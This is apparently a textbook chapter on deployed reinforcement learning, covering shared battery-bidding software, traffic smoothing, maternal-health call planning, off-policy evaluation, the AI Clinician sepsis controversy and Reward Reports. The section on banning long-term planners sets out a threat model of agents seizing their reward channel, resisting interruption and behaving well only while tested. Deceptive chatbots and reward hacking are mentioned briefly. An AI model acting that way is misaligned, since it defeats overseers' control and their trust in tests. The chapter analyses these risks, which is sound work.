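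Some of the most detailed recent evidence concerns competitors that use the same software. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries that sell power in Australia's electricity market. Many owners leave the bidding to software from Tesla or Fluence. Eschenbaum recalculated the market's results as if a battery had offered more power at the going price.

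Suppose the extra power would have earned the battery's owner $100 but cost other owners with the same software $150 by lowering the market price. A battery run only for its owner's profit would offer the power, while one run for the joint profit of everyone using the software would hold it back. In the evening peak, the batteries' bids were consistent with giving the other owners' profits almost full weight, but only when one provider's software ran more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity near the market price. None of 500 comparison groups of batteries that used different software explained the bids as well.

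Eschenbaum estimates that this behaviour costs consumers about $5.5 million a year. The behaviour is good evidence that shared software can weaken competition between separate owners. It shows little about independent agents that learn to coordinate, because the same program makes the bids on both sides.

### Smoother traffic and better-timed calls

Agents can also use their influence on people to help those people. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes, the next brakes slightly harder, and the wave of braking grows as it moves backwards until cars stop. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for both its own driver and the drivers behind it.

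In November 2022 researchers tested this with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers, which the team developed in simulation before the road test. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the test ran for five days in the morning rush hour, with more than 150 trained drivers and almost 300 roadside cameras. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

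*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the energy savings in its field test at 15 to 20 per cent for traffic near the controlled cars, not for the whole motorway. In earlier simulations based on recorded trips from the same motorway, learned controllers saved more than 15 per cent of fuel on trips with many waves when they drove 4 per cent of the cars. The team also tested controllers it had designed mathematically, so the field result is stronger evidence for smoothing traffic than for using reinforcement learning to do it.

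The Indian charity ARMMAN uses planning to decide whom to call. It sends free automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening. Staff can phone some of them to encourage them to start again, but there are far too many to call them all.

Suppose two mothers have stopped listening, and a call to either raises her chance of listening next week from 10 to 40 per cent. Once listening, the first mother has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each week and the second has a 30 per cent chance. A planner that looks only one week ahead values the two calls equally. Over the long run, the call to the first mother adds 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5 weeks of listening and the call to the second adds 0.3/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. The 0.8 and 0.2 are each mother's chance of continuing minus her 10 per cent chance of returning without a call.

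ARMMAN's planner treats the problem as a restless bandit, in which each mother's state can change whether or not anyone calls her. It estimates the probabilities of these changes from earlier data, scores each mother by the long-run benefit of a call and selects those with the highest scores. In 2022 Aditya Mate and colleagues reported a seven-week study of 23,003 participants that compared the planner with the charity's usual service and with calling mothers in a fixed order. The planner reduced drops in engagement by about 30 per cent.

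The study had comparison groups and a large sample, so it is good evidence that the calls worked better when the planner chose who received them, though it measured listening rather than health. The planner used probabilities from past data instead of learning by trial and error during the study, so the benefit came from looking ahead rather than from exploration.

### The case for banning capable long-term planners

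The harms so far come from fairly simple systems. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that a much more capable agent with a long horizon could become impossible to control. They want governments to stop developers from building such agents.

An agent can collect reward either by doing its task or by taking control of whatever delivers the reward. Suppose doing the task earns 1 per step, while taking control earns nothing for 50 steps and then 2 per step. With discount factor γ, taking control has the higher return if 2γ⁵⁰ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.986. People might interrupt the agent before it succeeds, so it would also have a reason to stop them from interfering.

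Cohen and his co-authors don't think safety tests can solve this problem. An agent capable enough to recognise a test can behave well until the test is over, and giving it a realistic opportunity to take control would itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, require developers to report on systems that come close, and control the resources needed to build them.

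One reply is Alex Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, and that the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. A chatbot rewarded for correct answers might simply be good at answering questions. This weakens the case for inferring an agent's aims from its training objective. But such an agent isn't necessarily safe, because another long-term goal could also give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

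The ban would also be hard to define. A heating controller may have a discount factor close to 1 and be harmless, so the rule would depend on where regulators set the capability threshold. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify a system's horizon. A language model trained only on short tasks may still be able to plan long ones, and a company that keeps retraining a short-term recommender on new data may cause long-term effects that nobody specified.

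The argument about tests is a stronger reason not to rely on good results than not to test. An agent that behaves well may be hiding something, but developers learn something useful if it tries to disable its monitor. Tests can therefore justify stopping a project even if they can't prove that it is safe to continue.

Developers may also have alternatives to a ban, such as MONA, which shortens the agent's horizon and leaves long-term judgements to an overseer. MONA would sacrifice some performance, and it works only if developers choose to use it. Cohen and his co-authors want a legal rule partly because companies have a commercial reason to build the more capable agent. Their proposal would not affect the traffic controllers or ARMMAN's planner, which are far below any plausible threshold. It also would not address chatbots that learn to deceive users within two turns.

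### Overseeing many small decisions

A person can check an AI system's advice to a doctor before the doctor acts on it. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that this kind of oversight breaks down when a system makes hundreds of small decisions in a short time. They give the example of a system that constantly adjusts a building's energy use. If it makes one decision a second, it makes 86,400 a day. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each decision could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, or about 3 per cent.

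Designers can set limits in advance, so that the system switches off and alerts someone if the temperature leaves a permitted range. Whittlestone and colleagues question whether this is enough oversight, and suggest that in some cases it may be better to wait until people can supervise such systems properly. Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to supervise, because a reviewer who understood an earlier policy may not understand the current one.

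Limits work best when a bad decision is visible on its own. In our video app, a reviewer could correctly approve every clip and still miss that 10 per cent of the remaining broad users were becoming hooked each day. To notice this, the company would have to track how users change over months and compare them with similar people who received different recommendations.

Some effects also occur outside the designer's model. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of a news recommender that rewards clicks. The designer assumes that the supply of articles will stay the same, but editors respond by writing more sensational headlines. Because designers can rarely predict such effects, CHAI recommends documenting how the system and its surroundings change (the next section describes its Reward Reports).

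### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

All these agents influence people, and most do so over many steps, so neither influence nor a long horizon is enough to identify the harmful ones.

| Use | How the agent can raise its reward | Who may lose | Whether those people's interests are in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic smoothing | Change speeds and gaps | Nearby drivers | Largely, through fuel use |
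| Maternal health calls | Get mothers to listen again | Mothers who receive no call | Partly, through listening |
| Video recommendation | Suit viewers' tastes or change them | Viewers | Only as far as watching reflects satisfaction |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | Help users or mislead them | Susceptible users | Only as far as users can judge the reply |
| Pricing | Keep a rival's price high | Customers | No |

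ARMMAN's planner tries to change people's habits, as the video app does. But the mothers are meant to benefit from the habit, and the planner can only decide whether someone calls them, so it can't invent a frightening message to keep them listening. A chatbot has a much larger set of actions, so it is more likely to find a way to earn approval without helping.

Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* proposes judging a use of reinforcement learning by how well engineers can model the system, whether the effects stay within that system, and whether rules already constrain it. Power grids do well by these standards because engineers understand the physics and can rule out dangerous actions, while social media feeds do badly because their effects spread far beyond the individual user. These standards are useful for assessing the risk of accidents, but they may not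 reveal when a reward conflicts with other people's interests. The simulated pricing market had exact rules and only two sellers, and the agents still learned to overcharge.

A helpful use can also become harmful at scale. A few controlled cars can smooth traffic for everyone, but CHAI warns that if most cars were autonomous and minimised their own travel time, they could crowd out human drivers. Likewise, the battery software affected competition only once a single provider had a large enough market share.

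A designer can look for these problems before training by listing the changes in people that would raise the return, as we did for the video app. If those people would object to one of the changes, the designer can remove the actions that cause it or penalise it in the reward. Shortening the horizon is a last resort, because it also removes the incentive to make changes that people want, and it won't help if the harmful action earns its reward immediately.

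## Testing a policy before and after it is put to use

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another one. A shop can compare two advertisements by counting how often people clicked on each, but old records are much less useful for judging a policy for a sequence of decisions, because they show what followed the choices people made at the time. If the new policy would have chosen differently at the first step, the rest of the record describes events that it might never have led to.

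### Reweighting old records

Importance sampling gives extra weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often than the old one. With N records, where record n has return Rₙ, the estimated value of the new policy is

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

The weight of a record with T decisions is a product of T ratios:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

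Here π_new gives the action probabilities under the new policy, and π_old gives them under the policy that produced the records.

Suppose a clinic made ten decisions for each of 10,000 patients and tossed a coin each time to choose between two treatments. The new policy always picks the same treatment in a given situation. Where the recorded treatment matches the policy's choice, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and otherwise it is 0, so a single mismatch makes the patient's whole weight zero. Only 1 record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches at all ten steps, so about ten of the 10,000 patients count, each with a weight of 1,024.

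If 70 per cent of patients recover under the new policy, an average over ten of them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The formula's error can be even larger, because the number of matching records also varies. If 15 match and 11 of those patients recovered, the estimate is 1,024 × 11 / 10,000, an impossible recovery rate of 113 per cent. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which gives 11/15, or 73 per cent. That estimate still comes from only 15 people, and the method is somewhat biased in small samples.

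More records count towards the estimate if the new policy sometimes picks the other treatment. The table gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative.

| How often the new policy picks its preferred treatment | Effective sample size from 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 80% | 460 |
| 60% | 6,800 |

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, therefore advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do and always to check how many records carry any weight. Analysts also have to know π_old. This is easy if a coin toss decided the treatment, but if doctors decided, analysts have to estimate π_old, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on how accurate the estimate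 is.

### When the records leave out the reason for a choice

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug helps both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Share who get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Mildly ill | 5% | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who can see how ill each patient was will correctly estimate that 22.5 per cent would die if everybody got the drug and 30 per cent if nobody did. If the records omit severity, the analyst sees that 36.5 per cent of treated patients died and 14 per cent of untreated ones. "Never treat" then looks like the best policy, with an estimated death rate less than half the true one. More records would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

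Every method in this part of the section assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past choices and the results. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm this, so someone who knows the disease must judge whether the records are complete enough. Randomised choices avoid the problem, which is one reason the limits on message probabilities in the toothbrushing trial were useful.

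### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted value estimation can use records that agree with the new policy at only some steps. The analyst learns values from the records much as in Q-learning, but uses the next state's entry for the action the new policy would take there instead of the highest entry. In the clinic, about 5,000 records agree with the new policy at any one step. The method can use all of them by joining the first step of one patient's record to the second step of another's. This works only if the state contains everything relevant from a patient's past, the table or network can represent the true values, and doctors sometimes took the actions that the new policy favours.

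Doubly robust estimates combine a model with importance weights. For a single decision, each record contributes

Q(s, a_new) + w × [R − Q(s, a)]

where Q is the model's prediction, a_new is the new policy's action and a is the action in the record. Suppose the model predicts that 80 per cent of patients will recover on the new policy's treatment, but only 60 per cent do. Half the patients received that treatment, each with a weight of 2, and their results fall short of the prediction by 0.2 on average. The correction averages ½ × 2 × (−0.2) = −0.2, which brings the estimate down to the correct 0.6. If the model had been right, the correction would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The estimate is therefore sound in large samples if either the model or π_old is right, but neither part can make up for a missing record of severity.

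A simulator lets the designer run the new policy in full as often as they like, including in emergencies that rarely appear in records. In medicine, researchers often build the simulator from the same records, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes for sepsis. The simulator then has the same gaps as the records. One that left out severity would reproduce the hospital's overall death rate of 25 per cent exactly, because it would copy how often doctors gave the drug and what followed. But it would also predict that deaths fall to 14 per cent if doctors stop giving the drug. A simulator must be able to reproduce past results, but doing so doesn't show that it can predict what a different policy would do.

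### What the AI Clinician did

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids given through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They often disagree about how much of each to give, and too much fluid can damage organs. The result may not be known for weeks, so the problem seems well suited to reinforcement learning.

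In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which presented a system for choosing these doses. They took 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American teaching hospital, used 80 per cent of them for training and divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states using 48 measurements. It then chose one of 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The return came from a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

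The researchers built 500 versions, picked the one with the best cautious estimate of its value and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the system's policy a value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9. On average, the system recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the system's recommendations.

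If we ignore discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 8 per cent of patients die, compared with the 16.4 per cent who died before discharge in the test hospitals. A reduction that large would be extraordinary in a disease where, as the researchers noted, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

The patients were treated before the AI Clinician existed, so no doctor had seen its recommendations, and the doses that matched them only happened to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, nevertheless reports that deaths were lower when prescribers "followed the AI Clinician's suggestions".

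### The criticisms

Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had tested a similar system on sepsis records from the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy recommended throughout their stay. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

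Weighted importance sampling rated a policy of never treating anyone highest, because the estimate counted only patients who had needed neither drug. Estimates from a fitted model varied little but were far too optimistic. They put the learned policy's value at about 70, when about 50 on the study's scale already meant that nobody died.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies favoured an option for which there was hardly any data. The recommendations depended heavily on how the researchers grouped patients into states. When they repeated the grouping with a different random start, the new policy matched the old one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

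Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the recommendations. They found this pattern for their own system, but they found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave. A large gap between the recommended dose and the actual dose therefore mostly identified very sick patients. This makes the AI Clinician's result on matching doses much weaker evidence for its recommendations.

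Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained their own version of the system on 5,366 patients and found that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They also questioned the system's four-hour steps, which are long for a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and its reward, which ignored short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up.

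In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter's group had used a different model and included only patients who received both drugs. They accepted that the score for giving no drugs comes from the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their own system gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so its score can't come from withholding treatment. They defended the reward by citing trials in which better short-term measurements went with worse survival, and called the four-hour steps a compromise with the available data.

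The defence of the reward is convincing, because a policy that only makes the blood pressure look good has the same fault as any short-sighted agent. The reply on importance sampling is weaker, because it rules out one source of bias but doesn't show that the patients who matched the system's policy were typical. Komorowski and colleagues added that in two-thirds of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action. But a patient's record has to match the policy at every step, and if 5 per cent of patients match at each of three independent steps, only 1 in 8,000 matches at all three.

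They also reported a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, in which the death rate was 22.47 per cent, compared with an actual rate of 22.5 per cent. As in the example with the missing severity, this tests the model on the doctors' policy, not the new one. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on current patients.

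### What prospective work has shown by 2026

The first prospective studies of the AI Clinician could not show whether it saves lives, because they did not assign patients to treatment with or without it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards to check the system against before it is used. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a study with 64 participants, including patients and doctors, in which senior doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. Syfrah lists the same study as observational, at two London hospital trusts. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* describes a further study, planned for 15 participants, to refine the tool.

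Newer systems are at a similar stage. OVISS recommends when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by clinicians, explains that such medical systems are trained and tested on historical data. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to try it in real clinical settings.

The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid management is still retrospective. Another review, *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, finds that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation.

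*The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) reports that randomised trials have found no difference in outcomes between giving sepsis patients more fluid and giving them less. Those trials compared general strategies, so doses tailored to each patient could still help. But their results mean that the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid is not in itself a reason to trust it.

### Releasing a policy in stages

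A designer can use records to rule out bad policies and find promising ones, but needs new data to find out whether a policy works. The safest approach is to collect that data in stages and decide beforehand what result would stop the release.

The first step is **silent running**, in which the system receives live data and stores its recommendations, but nobody acts on them. This reveals faults that tests on old records miss. The AI Clinician, for instance, learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. Experts can also review a sample of recommendations for obvious dangers. If they find none in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

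A silent run can also expose a system that fails in new hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a widely used sepsis alert that caught only 33 per cent of cases in an independent check, where 88 per cent of its alerts were false. But a silent run can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed its advice.

A small randomised trial assigns patients to the old or new policy by chance, so severity can't determine which one they get. Assigning 100 patients to the new policy would give the clinic ten times as many relevant records as its 10,000 old ones provide. Without random assignment, even prospective results are hard to interpret. The same review describes a study of another sepsis alert in which deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded within three hours. Staff decided which alerts to act on, so some of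 that difference may come from the patients they chose.

A small trial mainly tests safety and whether people use the system as intended. With 100 patients per group and a usual death rate of 20 per cent, it could reliably detect an increase in deaths only if the rate reached about 38 per cent. Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent takes about 900 patients per group. Other outcomes can provide more information per patient. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), a trial of fluids and vasopressors in early septic shock, used the number of days each patient was alive and out of hospital by day 90.

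If the system only gives advice, the trial tests the system and doctor together. A recommendation has an effect only if somebody acts on it, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out, and people may follow bad advice too readily. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which doctors were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation if it came with a paragraph of reasoning. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) continues the research on these effects.

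**Limited release** extends the policy to a few wards or a small share of users. It keeps the limits on exploration described earlier and includes a quick way to return to the old policy. Some comparable wards or users should stay on the old policy. If deaths rise from 20 to 25 per cent in both groups, the cause is probably a change in the patients. If they rise only under the new policy, the designer should suspect the policy.

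**Monitoring** has to continue after full release, because three things can go wrong even if the trial was sound:

- The environment can drift. A hospital may admit different patients, buy new equipment or change how staff record a drug, and the policy then meets situations for which it has little data. Designers can watch for this by comparing current inputs with the training data.
- Users can change their behaviour. Doctors may start to wait for a recommendation instead of forming their own view. Agreement with the system then rises whether or not its advice is good, and a system retrained on those records learns from its own influence. Asking doctors to write down their choice before they see the advice, in a sample of cases, helps to measure this.
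- Exploration can disappear. If everybody follows one fixed policy, the new records contain nothing about the alternatives, so nobody can use them to evaluate a change.

A small amount of randomisation solves only part of the last problem. Suppose the clinic takes its preferred treatment 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. A proposed policy that differs from the clinic's preference in one of the ten decisions agrees with about 315 of 10,000 records, and one that differs in two agrees with only about 17. The records from a released policy can therefore support small improvements, but a large change needs a new trial.

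### Reward Reports

Monitoring is easier if designers have written down what they expected. Gilbert and colleagues propose a document called a Reward Report, which designers start before release and update for as long as the system runs. The report covers the system's owner, its goals, the people it affects, its technical details and test results, and the plan for maintaining it. Designers also list measures they watch but leave out of the reward, events that should trigger a review, and every change with the reason for it.

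In their earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues identify four design choices that such a report should explain, and link each to a risk.

| Design choice | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the agent looks | Inappropriate flow of information | A recommender with a longer horizon starts to use data about how to keep both viewers and video makers on the platform |
| What earns reward | Reward hacking | A robot goes around a maze instead of through it |
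| What information the agent receives | Regulatory capture | Cities redesign roads to suit one company's sensors |
| Whether several agents learn together | Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it | Trading programs react to each other and cause a sudden crash |

The typology is useful as a list of questions, but the pairs are less neat than they look in the table. Several agents can cause harm, as the pricing programs did, without gaming any measure, and a long horizon can lead an agent to change people's tastes even if information flows properly. "Regulatory capture" normally means a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control, which is only loosely related to leaving out sensor data.

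A sample report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, shows what an entry looks like. It gives the score that determines a film's place in the list:

0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by recent popularity)

Both ranks run from 0 to 1. A film with ranks of 0.90 and 0.20 scores 0.83, while one with 0.85 and 0.90 scores 0.855 and so appears higher, although the user would probably rate it lower. According to the report, the system looks only one step ahead, and the site records when people rate a film but not when they watch it, which makes it hard to detect how recommendations affect viewing. An outsider could use these entries to question both the popularity bonus and any claim that the site has no effect on taste.

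Another sample follows an invented traffic controller near a motorway exit in California through six versions. Traffic on the real road flows worse than the simulator predicted, so engineers extend the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres. Officials then notice that the controller slows diesel vehicles. They add a measure of diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because there have been no more accidents or complaints from drivers. At their next meeting, they note that fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. A month later, residents of a nearby town complain that lorries are driving past their homes.

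The log lets the officials trace the complaints to the controller, which they could not do from measurements at the exit alone. But they had recorded the warning two versions earlier and decided not to act on it. A report of this kind works only if somebody has the authority to change or stop the system and a firm threshold for doing so.

There is little sign that companies have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the samples themselves, although Meta's team helped with the one on its chatbot BlenderBot 3. According to that report, Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the chatbot. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions, but names no organisation that uses the reports for its own products. Lambert explains in a *Deep RL Course* lesson that many important systems are hidden inside largely unregulated companies, so the public has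 to document them. Volunteers can describe what a system appears to optimise, but only the company knows which rewards it rejected and what its own tests found.
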